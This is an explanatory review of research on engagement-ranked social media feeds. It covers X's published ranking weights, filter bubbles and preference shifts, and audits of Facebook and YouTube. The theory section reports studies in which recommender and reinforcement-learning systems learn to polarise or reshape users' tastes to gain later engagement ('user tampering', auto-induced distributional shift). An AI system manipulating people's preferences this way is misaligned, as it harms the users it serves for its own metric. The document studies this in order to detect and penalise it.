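# Engagement-Optimised and Generative Recommenders: Evidence on Filter Bubbles, User Preferences and Wellbeing

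## What engagement ranking is and what it is said to do

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. Social media feeds, video autoplay, music playlists and online shops all use them, and a single app often runs separate ones for its main feed, suggested accounts, notifications and advertisements. On the large social platforms, the order depends mostly on predictions of engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement-based ranking orders items by a weighted sum of these predictions.

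*Better Feeds*, a report by a group of academics and practitioners (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), explains the commercial reason for ranking by engagement. People who spend more time on a platform see more advertisements and leave more data for targeting later ones. In the report's example, TikTok's system predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or watch a video, and the company judges the system by how much time users spend and whether they come back.

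### How a feed gets its order

Moehring and colleagues divide recommendation into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. It then uses a rough method that needs little computation to pick candidates the user might care about from a pool that can run to billions of items. In the third stage, ranking, it scores each candidate for that user. Finally, it reorders the results to serve other goals, such as preventing one author's posts from filling the screen.

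X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code behind its For You feed in 2026. According to X's summary, the feed draws candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which traces the August version of the code, reports that one request collects a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The extra 15 make up for posts that later safety checks remove.

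Scoring takes two steps. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for this user and this post, the probability of each possible action. X's model makes about sixty such predictions, and some concern things the company would like to avoid, such as the user muting the author or reporting the post. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

*score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)*

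The probabilities come from data, but the company chooses the weights, which set how much a reply counts relative to a like. Staff change the weights often, so Twitter kept them in a file separate from its code, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in 2023 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In a more complex design, a single neural network produces the score directly. It is trained on past actions that the company has labelled with values, so the labels reflect the company's judgement.

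Platforms already use the reordering stage to add variety, which is relevant to the debate about narrow feeds. In X's August code, an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, and a further step separates posts that resemble one another. Moehring and colleagues argue that such rules serve a platform's own interests, because a monotonous feed may increase engagement this week but reduce use of the platform later. However, another of X's adjustments favours familiar accounts by reducing the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow to 75% of their original value.

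### A worked example

According to Narayanan, Twitter became the first major social platform to publish its engagement formula when it released its code in March 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights by parameter name, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. An earlier version of the file seems to have given replies twice that weight, since *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, equated one reply with 27 retweets.

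In an invented example, Post A is a pleasant photograph and Post B is a provocative claim. Most people who reply to Post B object to it.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Like term | Reply term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.0675 | 0.1175 |
| Post B | 2% | 3% | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.405 | 0.415 |

The user is five times more likely to like A, but B scores three and a half times as high, so B, the post people argue with, ranks higher. These two terms don't measure whether a reply is friendly. However, Twitter's full formula also lowered a post's score heavily for predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", and provocative posts presumably attract more of it.

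X now uses the same kind of sum with different weights. In August 2026 a like counted 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20 (Hutchinson, 2026, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*). By December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, according to Peter Mick's reading of the public code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. With the August weights, post B would still win, by 0.16 to 0.075. But the August list in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, also includes a weight of −43.2 for "not interested". B would lose its lead if the predicted chance of that click were just 0.2 percentage points higher for B than for A. Whether a formula of this type favours quarrels therefore depends on all the weights and on how well the model predicts annoyance.

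A report carries a weight of −234. Antipov explains that this weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the probability of a like. Some users mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day.

### Six complaints that need different evidence

Critics of these feeds often make several accusations at once, and evidence for one can be silent on the others.

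The oldest claim is about what people get to see. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about readers who could filter the news to their own taste, each receiving what the technologist Nicholas Negroponte had called "the Daily Me". Sunstein argued that democracy needs citizens to see material they did not choose and to share some experiences with strangers. Like-minded people who talk mainly to each other also tend to adopt more extreme versions of their existing views. An echo chamber, in this sense, is a setting where people mostly meet views they already hold, and it can arise without any algorithm.

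The activist Eli Pariser applied this worry to algorithms in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He had noticed conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed after Facebook recorded that he clicked more often on liberal friends' links. Someone who buys a partisan newspaper knows its slant, but personalisation is hidden and starts without the reader asking for it. A filter bubble is the narrowing of what one user sees because of personalisation. Later writers blur the distinction between filter bubbles and echo chambers. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) credits Pariser with popularising the term and describes it as the concern that recommendations "trap users in ideological echo chambers". Its indicators of an echo chamber include both tightly knit social networks and a falling variety of topics, although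 a person in a tight network may still see a varied feed.

Homogenisation is a different complaint, that different users see increasingly similar items. Suppose two people each see ten topics, five of them in common. If each ends up with two topics and no overlap, both feeds have narrowed and become less alike. If they end up with the same ten, the feeds have become more alike without narrowing. Much of the computer science literature uses the term "information cocoon", usually to mean narrowing through repeated feedback. Some papers also include homogenisation, so readers cannot tell from the term alone what an author measured.

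Another claim is that feeds cause preference shifts, which are lasting changes in what users want caused by what the system showed them. A preference shift looks much like good prediction. If someone's feed fills up with cycling videos, the system may have created an interest in cycling or detected an existing one, and a record of clicks cannot easily show which. To tell the difference, researchers have to measure the person's tastes outside the feed or see whether they persist after the feed changes.

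Polarisation can mean that opinions on issues move apart, or it can mean affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Surveys often measure this warmth on a scale from 0 to 100. Narrow exposure does not automatically lead to either kind of polarisation, and hostility can also grow when exposure is wide. For example, someone who sees the other side's views every day, but always in their most insulting form, may come to like its supporters less.

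The remaining two complaints, compulsive use and lower wellbeing, concern users' private lives. Use is compulsive when people want to cut back but do not. Wellbeing here means life satisfaction, mood, or symptoms of anxiety and depression, as measured in studies. Moehring and colleagues distinguish the harm a single item can do, for instance by encouraging self-harm, from harm through usage, where no item is objectionable but people lose sleep or hours of their time. Long sessions do not establish either complaint, since people can also spend a whole evening reading a novel they enjoy.

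### What people do and what they say they want

Engagement-based ranking is based on the assumption that behaviour is a good guide to what people want. Economists call a want inferred from choices a revealed preference, an idea from Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked.

People sometimes engage with posts they say they don't like, and the platforms know this. In a 2018 company note quoted by Moehring and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts the closer these come to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Zuckerberg took this for a natural pattern. Moehring and colleagues argue instead that ranking rewards certain posts and creators learn to make more of them, so the platform is partly responsible for the resulting engagement. The dispute matters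 because a company that helps to produce the behaviour it measures is in a different position from one that only observes what people want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) discusses a study of X feeds that extends the comparison to users' values.

Survey answers are also imperfect evidence of what users value, because few users respond and some describe the tastes they would like to have. Some actions are better evidence than others. Moehring and colleagues place signals on several scales, including from impulsive to deliberate and from ambiguous to clear. A quick reshare of an unread link gives a platform little information. A long comment usually takes thought, but it may be a rant, and nobody can tell whether the writer liked the post without reading the comment. Moehring and colleagues would rely more on deliberate signals, but would keep an impulsive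 one if research found that it better predicted what people value. The line between stated preferences and behaviour is also unclear, since the group classes purchases and up-votes as stated preferences, although both are things people do.

### How researchers isolate and compare effects

Heavy users of social media differ from light users to begin with. If lonely people scroll more because they are lonely, scrolling and loneliness will be correlated even if scrolling does no harm. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to the ranked feed or an alternative, which makes the groups alike on average in every other respect. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

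The measured effect of a ranked feed depends on what it is compared with. Replacing it with a chronological feed, newest post first, measures the effect of ranking, while paying people to leave the platform measures the effect of everything on it, including messages from friends. Chronological order is not a neutral baseline either, since it rewards accounts that post constantly. In an experiment on a few thousand users, creators also keep writing for the old ranking, so the results cannot show what would happen if the whole platform changed. Experiments can also miss slow effects, so Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or longer and to publish how the groups compare.

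Because studies use different scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (σ), the typical spread of an outcome among people. If life satisfaction scores on a ten-point scale typically lie about 2 points from the average, a rise of 0.2 points is an effect of 0.1σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile. As a rule of thumb, the psychologist Jacob Cohen called 0.2σ small, 0.5σ medium and 0.8σ large. These labels are only a rough guide, because an average effect of 0.1σ may reflect serious harm to a few people and none to the rest.

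### Three meanings of "generative recommender"

Researchers and companies now use one name for three kinds of system:

- In the strict sense, a model that produces recommendations by generating item codes, called semantic IDs, one after another, instead of scoring a list of candidates.
- A language model that works as a reranker: it reorders, hides or adds items in an existing feed according to values the user has stated.
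- A system that generates the content itself, whether a video, an article or a chatbot's reply.

Developers may describe any of these as "preference-aligned" if further training has pushed the model toward outputs that score higher on a reward signal, which can be engagement. A system's underlying technology doesn't show which category it belongs to. X built its current ranking model on Grok, its chatbot's model. The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but it still estimates the probability of each kind of engagement for every candidate post, as Twitter's models did in 2023.

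## What theory predicts: misread wants, feedback loops and shifted preferences

A ranking model can accurately predict engagement with each post and still produce a feed that serves people badly. Theorists have described three ways this can happen. Behaviour can be a poor guide to what a person wants. Showing someone an item can strengthen the taste that led the system to choose it. A system optimised for future clicks can also get more of them by changing the user's preferences. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one does not refute the others.

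### Misreading: longer sessions that are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper's model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The platform in the model tries to make users happy and has no profit motive, but it can observe only how long they stay.

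A session is a stream of items. While the reflective self is interested, each item has an average value of v, and the person gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item this interest continues with probability q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the person would like to leave. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, and when it does, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The unwanted extra items number p/(1 − p) on average, and each one costs W. This gives:

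*expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

If the second quantity is negative, the user stays away from the platform.

When W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, a session with no moreishness (p = 0) lasts 10 items and is worth 5 to the user. If p rises to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and its value drops to 1. At p = 5/6 the user stays for 15 items and gains nothing, and any further increase makes them quit altogether. A company that watched only session length would see steady growth followed by sudden departures. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with zero value.

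However, session length doesn't show whether a feed is worthless. If p stays at zero and q rises to 14/15, sessions average 15 items, as they do with the worthless feed, but each session is worth 7.5.

Moreishness is not always harmful either, because gripping content may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the value of a session peaks at p = 0.5, where it lasts 11 items and is worth 6, more than in the original feed. Beyond that point sessions keep getting longer but their value falls, reaching zero at about 19 items. Longer sessions therefore indicate higher value only up to the peak, and the platform cannot tell from session length when it has passed it.

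In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. The second case can occur without an impulsive self, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. The model therefore supports criticism of engagement ranking for particular kinds of content, but not in general.

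The model assumes that the reflective self, when deciding whether to open the app, correctly predicts how the impulsive self will behave. On average, then, nobody in the model is worse off than they would be without the platform. Real people who underestimate how long they will stay could be worse off.

A platform could find out which kind of content it has by asking users how satisfied they were and comparing their answers with session length. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content probably has high value and high moreishness. In the model, break reminders cut time most where moreishness is high, and may do little elsewhere.

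*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) explains why a platform can fail its users by ranking items simply by what they say is good for them. In the paper's model, each item has enrichment, its real value to the user, and temptation, its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and they give enrichment more weight when rating items than when choosing them. They can also always do something off the platform instead. For example, one of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later, then finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

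Some invented scores show the problem. Suppose that a user's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |

If the platform recommends only the lecture, the user leaves to gamble, but if it recommends the popular science show, the user stays and gets some benefit. In simulations with 1,000 users, ranking by clicks benefited users more than ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching. When the tempting items were on the platform, both methods drew users away from better activities.

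Anwar and his co-authors propose recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for what the user might do instead. A student who should be revising might therefore be shown something dull. This method did best in every simulation they report, but it requires a platform to know how valuable people's time is elsewhere. The test on real film ratings also needed simulated clicks, because the data contained none. They think the model suits YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds such as X, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

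### Feedback loops: tastes that grow with exposure

Both of these models assume that people's tastes stay fixed, but the kind of feedback loop that worries critics requires tastes to change. Suppose a user clicks on topic A with probability 0.6 and on topic B with probability 0.5. Each time the system shows a topic, the user's click rate for it rises, by 0.02 for A and by 0.06 for B. A greedy system, which always shows whatever is most likely to get a click now, starts with A and keeps picking it because each showing raises A's rate. After ten showings, A's rate is 0.8 and B's is still 0.5. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.3, even though every prediction was correct and nobody set out to change the user. The same reasoning lies behind closed-loop simulations of generative recommenders and the lock-in hypothesis about language models.

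Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, ask when such a loop runs to an extreme. They call a user's interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. (They refer to this movement as an "echo chamber" and reserve "filter bubble" for the system's limited selection, but what they describe is closer to a preference shift.) They prove two results about an item that the system shows over and over:

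- *Weak degeneracy.* Interest will at some point be as far from its start as one cares to specify, though it may come back. This requires only that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising, and that interest below it always has a chance of falling.
- *Strong degeneracy.* Interest goes to an extreme and never returns. For this, each step must also be limited in size, and very high or very low interest must on average move further outward by at least some fixed amount.

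Even an interest that moved up or down by coin toss, with no reinforcement, would meet the conditions for weak degeneracy. Strong degeneracy is the worrying conclusion, and it assumes that extreme interests reinforce themselves. In a simple version of the model, tomorrow's interest is (1 + k) times today's, plus a constant b. Interest typically grows exponentially if k is positive, but it settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0, however often the system shows the item. Someone who is tired of cycling videos after the twentieth has a negative k. Whether interest keeps growing therefore depends on how people respond to repeated exposure, which Jiang and colleagues assume and do not measure.

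Their simulation explores how a system's design would affect users if tastes did behave this way. A simulated user was shown five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Under four of the five systems, the items the user saw and the items the user liked most both soon narrowed to five. The fifth system, which chose items at random, avoided this, but the user's interests still drifted slowly. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests caused faster drift than systems that had to learn them from clicks.

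Adding a little random error to that perfect system made the drift faster, and only larger amounts slowed it down. The two-topic example shows why. If random error makes the system show B twice at the start, B's rate reaches 0.62, just above A's 0.6. The greedy system then keeps showing B, whose appeal grows three times as fast as A's.

The best remedies Jiang and colleagues found were to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a steady rate, so that no single item has to appear endlessly. The constant flow of new posts on large platforms may not be enough, because an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and new topics arrive much more slowly than new posts.

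### More alike without getting narrower

Feedback loops can also run through other people's choices. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, simulated 1,000 users whose tastes never changed, so their results show what people consume, not what they come to want. Each item had a quality and a position on a single genre scale, and users preferred genres close to their own position. Over 100 rounds, users chose items based on rough impressions and a signal from the recommender, such as how many others had picked an item.

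The team measured two kinds of diversity. Intra-user diversity is how widely one person's choices spread across genres, averaged over all users. Inter-user diversity is how far apart different people's average genres are. Recommendations based on past consumption greatly reduced inter-user diversity but barely changed intra-user diversity. Most users' tastes are near the middle of the genre scale, so items there get chosen most, and the recommender then draws users from the edges toward those items.

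Whether this makes a filter bubble weaker or stronger depends on how it is measured. These researchers define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. Suppose inter-user diversity falls from 4 to 1 while intra-user diversity stays at 2. The ratio drops from 2 to 0.5, so the filter bubble shrinks by three quarters. Their measure of homogeneity, 1/√(inter² + intra²), doubles from 0.22 to 0.45. If a filter bubble instead means a narrower range for each user, it has not changed. The two kinds of diversity can also move in opposite directions. A feed of the most popular items within each genre brought users' averages closer together and widened the range each user consumed.

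Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, reach a gloomier conclusion with a model in which tastes change. Users have a confirmation bias, so they are likelier to approve of an item the better it matches their existing tastes. Approving of an item moves their tastes toward it, and disapproving moves them away. According to the abstract, less varied recommendations and more similar users "will inevitably occur". The proofs are narrower, because they leave out social influence, a main feature of the model, and any general tendency to rate items kindly or harshly. They also show two users growing more alike only if they already share a strong leaning on the same category, and continuing to do so indefinitely only if that category has the most items.

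Tang and colleagues ran simulations based on Ciao, a product review site. The variety of recommended categories fell over time at every level of personalisation they tried, and stronger personalisation meant less variety. The 2024 simulation found almost no narrowing for the average user. The papers use different data and measures, but they also make opposite assumptions about whether tastes respond to the feed, and which assumption is right is an empirical question.

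*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Feng, Xu and colleagues, reports that adding a small share of random items to recommendations does not help to counter narrowing. A language model simulated 200 film viewers for eight rounds, once instructed to explore beyond their tastes and once instructed to rely on the recommender. The paper's score is the number of genres recommended to the explorers divided by the number recommended to the reliant viewers. A higher score is supposed to mean that users who try to escape their bubble can. The score was lowest when random films replaced 30% of the recommendations, and it returned to its starting level only at about 70%.

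This score, though, is a ratio between the two groups, so it can fall even when everyone sees more variety. If explorers see 12 genres and reliant viewers 9.5, the score is 1.26. If each group sees one more genre, it falls to 1.24. The highest score for films, 1.35, went to a recommender that chose entirely at random, which is odd because that recommender ignores what users do. Presumably the explorers looked through more pages, because their instructions also made them more active. Feng and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against random items. Jiang and colleagues' finding that a little noise speeds up drift is a separate argument, and it holds only if tastes reinforce themselves.

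### An incentive to change the user

A greedy system changes tastes by accident, but a system that maximises clicks over a longer period can gain clicks by changing them. In the two-topic example, showing A ten times yields 6.9 expected clicks (0.6 + 0.62 + … + 0.78), while showing B ten times yields 7.7, or 7.66 if B's rate stops at 100% in the last round. Any mixture of the two yields fewer clicks than B alone. A system that plans ten rounds ahead therefore steers the user toward B, the taste that is easier to change, even though this yields fewer clicks at first. The result depends on the horizon, because A leads by 3.2 clicks to 3.1 over five rounds, the topics tie over six, and B leads only from seven onward.

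Jiang and colleagues' simulation included a system of this type. It ranked items by how far each response moved the user's interest and ignored how interested the user was at the time. Of the systems simulated, it produced the most long-run engagement and by far the fastest drift.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike named the broader problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's incoming data caused by its own outputs. Any recommender whose users react to it will cause some. Krueger and his co-authors asked whether training rewards a system for causing this shift, and showed that it can do so indirectly. In a toy environment, they trained programs to maximise only immediate reward, but some learned to sacrifice it for later gains once an outer process began copying the most successful programs.

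Ordinary product testing could work in the same way. A company might compare a feed favouring A with one favouring B and keep whichever gets more clicks. It would keep A after a five-round test but B after a ten-round test, even though neither feed plans ahead. Krueger and his co-authors suggest regularly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that it does not benefit from changes it caused.

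In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh study systems that plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. Evans and Kasirzadeh call it user tampering when such a system changes a user's opinions to get more engagement later. In their simulation of political recommendations, a standard learning algorithm learned to polarise users early and then serve them matching content. They assumed that polarising posts could change the simulated users' opinions and that these users would then be easier to please. The study shows that an algorithm can find this strategy when it increases engagement, but not that the strategy works on real users.

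Whether this matters in practice depends on how far ahead deployed systems plan. X's published ranking model predicts reactions to individual posts, which is close to the greedy case. Other companies have optimised over longer periods. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a YouTube recommender trained on rewards added up over several hours, and in 2023 Qingpeng Cai and colleagues described one at the Chinese video app Kuaishou trained to bring users back sooner. Neither paper measured whether users' tastes changed. But a lasting change of taste may take months, and a system cannot learn to exploit an effect that falls outside the period it is rewarded for.

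Product tests may be a more likely route to shifted preferences. A company that tests versions of its recommender for weeks and judges them by time spent and return visits, the measures TikTok uses, could end up favouring versions that shift users' tastes, even if every version is greedy. This requires the shift to raise engagement within the test period by enough to be distinguishable from noise.

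### Which shifts are bad, and compared with whom?

The arithmetic of the two-topic example doesn't show whether the planning system is bad for the user. If A is celebrity gossip and B is a language course, the user may be grateful for the push towards B. If B is gambling tips, they probably won't be, even though the click totals are the same.

A designer therefore needs a rule for telling good influence from bad, but the simple rules fail. If the rule relies on the user's original preferences, the system may not help anyone acquire a taste they did not already value. A system judged by the preferences users end up with will always win their approval if it persuades them thoroughly enough. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues examined eight such objectives and found that every one either rewarded influence people might not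 want or was too cautious to be useful.

Two years earlier, Carroll and different colleagues had proposed a safeguard in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Before releasing a new recommender, a company would train a model on past interactions to predict how the recommender would change people's tastes. It would then penalise the recommender for moving tastes too far from a trusted baseline, such as how they would have developed without interference. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative shifts and still got engagement. However, the method depends on having a good baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which system looks worse. The table extends the two-topic example by adding a feed that shows each topic five times. Distance is the sum of the differences in the two click rates.

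| Feed over ten rounds | Final rate for A | Final rate for B | Distance from starting tastes | Distance from tastes after an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (all A) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Planning (all B) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Even mix | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The planning system moves the user's tastes further from where they started, but the greedy system leaves them further from where the even mix would have taken them, because it has kept the user from discovering B. A penalty for changing the user would therefore steer designers towards the greedy system if they measured change from the starting tastes, and towards the planning system if they measured it from the even mix.

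Researchers use different baselines. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, treat a person's initial opinion as the true one. Their "reactive" users click less whenever they notice that their opinions have moved too far from it, which limits the drift. This usefully corrects models in which people passively absorb whatever a feed shows them. But the model also assumes that opinions return to their starting point once outside influence stops, which rules out lasting change. An initial opinion is also a strange baseline for a teenager, whose views would change over the years anyway.

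The alternative is to compare how the same person fares with and without the recommender. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that nobody can observe both outcomes in real life, so they simulated people choosing outings with and without recommendations. A standard recommender left 43.8% of the simulated travellers better off and 39.7% worse off than in the matching run without one. A recommender with much more accurate information about their preferences still left 27.8% worse off. These percentages depend on the simulation's design, but they show how a recommender could benefit people on average while leaving many of them worse off.

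Randomised experiments with real users can supply a baseline for groups, though not for individuals. They are also the way to measure the quantities that theory has to assume. Kleinberg and colleagues' p, Jiang and colleagues' k and the increments of 0.02 and 0.06 in the two-topic example are all inputs chosen by whoever built the model. No proof can establish how large they are for real people, or even whether k is positive. Ordinary click records may not reveal them either, because a greedy system that has shown a user only topic A has no data on how quickly the user would have come to like B. To find out, researchers have to show B to users who would not have been shown it by the system, then measure what those users want afterwards.

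## What audits of deployed feeds find

An audit records which items a deployed system selects for a user and compares them with a baseline, such as the same user's chronological feed. Most auditors have no access to the company's code or data. The baseline they choose also limits what they can conclude.

### How auditors study a feed from outside

One method compares a user's ranked feed with a chronological feed of posts from the accounts that user follows. If 20% of the chronological posts are angry and 30% of the ranked ones are, the user's choice of accounts doesn't explain the gap, but ranking may not explain all of it. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that X's For You feed also contains posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so this comparison combines the effect of ranking with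 that of a larger pool of posts. Past ranking also affects the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed showed them.

Auditors can also create automated accounts (sock puppets). A program logs in, watches or likes certain items and records what the platform offers next. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), a script logged in to each account twice a day in November 2022 and saved the first 50 tweets from both of its feeds. Researchers can run thousands of these accounts and vary one characteristic at a time, but the program may not behave like any real person. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism that such audits cannot show that the algorithm itself amplifies anything if they ignore user behaviour, because algorithms reflect preferences learned from users.

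Browsing logs record what real people did, but they usually omit recommendations people saw and ignored. They also cannot show what someone would have watched without recommendations.

None of these methods measures how a feed affects people. An audit can find more hostile posts in a feed without showing that the feed's readers become more hostile. The experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* give reason not to assume that this happens. To measure lasting effects, researchers have to vary the feeds people get, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026.

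### Facebook: a small effect of ranking

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, three Facebook researchers (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) made the first attempt to measure the filter bubble with the company's own data. They followed political and other serious news through three stages: what a person's friends shared, what appeared on the person's screen and what the person clicked. They studied 10.1 million US users who stated a political ideology on their profiles. An article counted as "cross-cutting" if the people who shared it were mostly on the other political side from the user, whatever the article argued.

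If liberals on Facebook had received news from random users, about 45% of it would have been cross-cutting, compared with 24% of the news their friends shared. For conservatives, the share fell from 40% to 35%. Ranking reduced it only a little further. Liberals were 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story that friends had shared than a congenial one, and conservatives were 5% less likely. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), the researchers' summary, reports that for both groups together, cross-cutting stories made up 29.5% of the news friends shared, 28.5% of the news people saw and 24.9% of the news they clicked.

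Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. This clearly holds if those choices include whom to befriend. For clicks alone, it holds only for conservatives, who were 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on one that matched their politics. For liberals the difference was 6%, slightly less than the effect of ranking. Choice and ranking are also hard to separate, because the ranking depended partly on which sites a user had clicked on before.

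The sample was also unusual. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the same researchers reported that 31% of men and 22% of women in the population they sampled from stated an ideology, and that frequent users were more likely to do so than occasional ones. They warned against generalising the results to the whole public.

A later and much larger study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023), used data on 208 million US users during the 2020 election. It found that liberal and conservative audiences were already highly segregated in the news they could have seen, more segregated in what they saw, and most segregated in what they engaged with. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 study, disputes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that this shows a filter bubble. Messing points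 to an experiment from the same election in which the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

Both findings can be true because their baselines differ. González-Bailón and colleagues compared the feed with everything a user could have seen, while the experiment compared it with the newest posts. Ranking could therefore show users a narrower range of posts than was available to them, but still less like-minded political content than chronological order would.

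### YouTube: congenial recommendations, few rabbit holes

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", because its recommendations seemed to grow more extreme with every video. Some early audits were consistent with this account. One crawler described in *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* started from videos about martial arts and tiny houses and reached conspiracy theories by following recommendations. YouTube changed its system in 2019 and later reported that watch time from recommendations of misinformation and "borderline" videos had fallen by half.

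Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed browsing logs in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. They found that far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the news audience and that their viewing matched their tastes elsewhere on the web. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing, but their data did not include the recommendations.

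In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) report data from 1,181 Americans who used a browser extension in the second half of 2020. The extension saved the videos they opened and the recommendations beside them. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. About half of all views of extremist videos, and of videos from a milder category the researchers called "alternative", came from links outside YouTube.

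Chen and colleagues also counted how often people entered a "rabbit hole". They defined this as following a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel that was of a more extreme type than the one the person was watching, when the person did not subscribe to it or to any other channel of its type. Recommendations followed to alternative or extremist channels accounted for 0.17% of video visits. Visits that met all three conditions accounted for 0.01% and were spread over 3% of participants.

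Under this strict definition, if someone follows one recommendation and then subscribes, their later visits don't count, even if the recommender started the habit. Chen and colleagues call their figure a lower bound and add that susceptible viewers may have been radicalised before the 2019 changes.

Automated accounts show what happens to a viewer who accepts every recommendation. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, then followed a trail of up to 20 "up next" videos. For accounts trained on very right-wing videos, the top homepage recommendation was very right-wing 65.5% of the time and very left-wing 3.2% of the time. For accounts trained on very left-wing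 videos, it was very left-wing 58% of the time and very right-wing 6.6% of the time.

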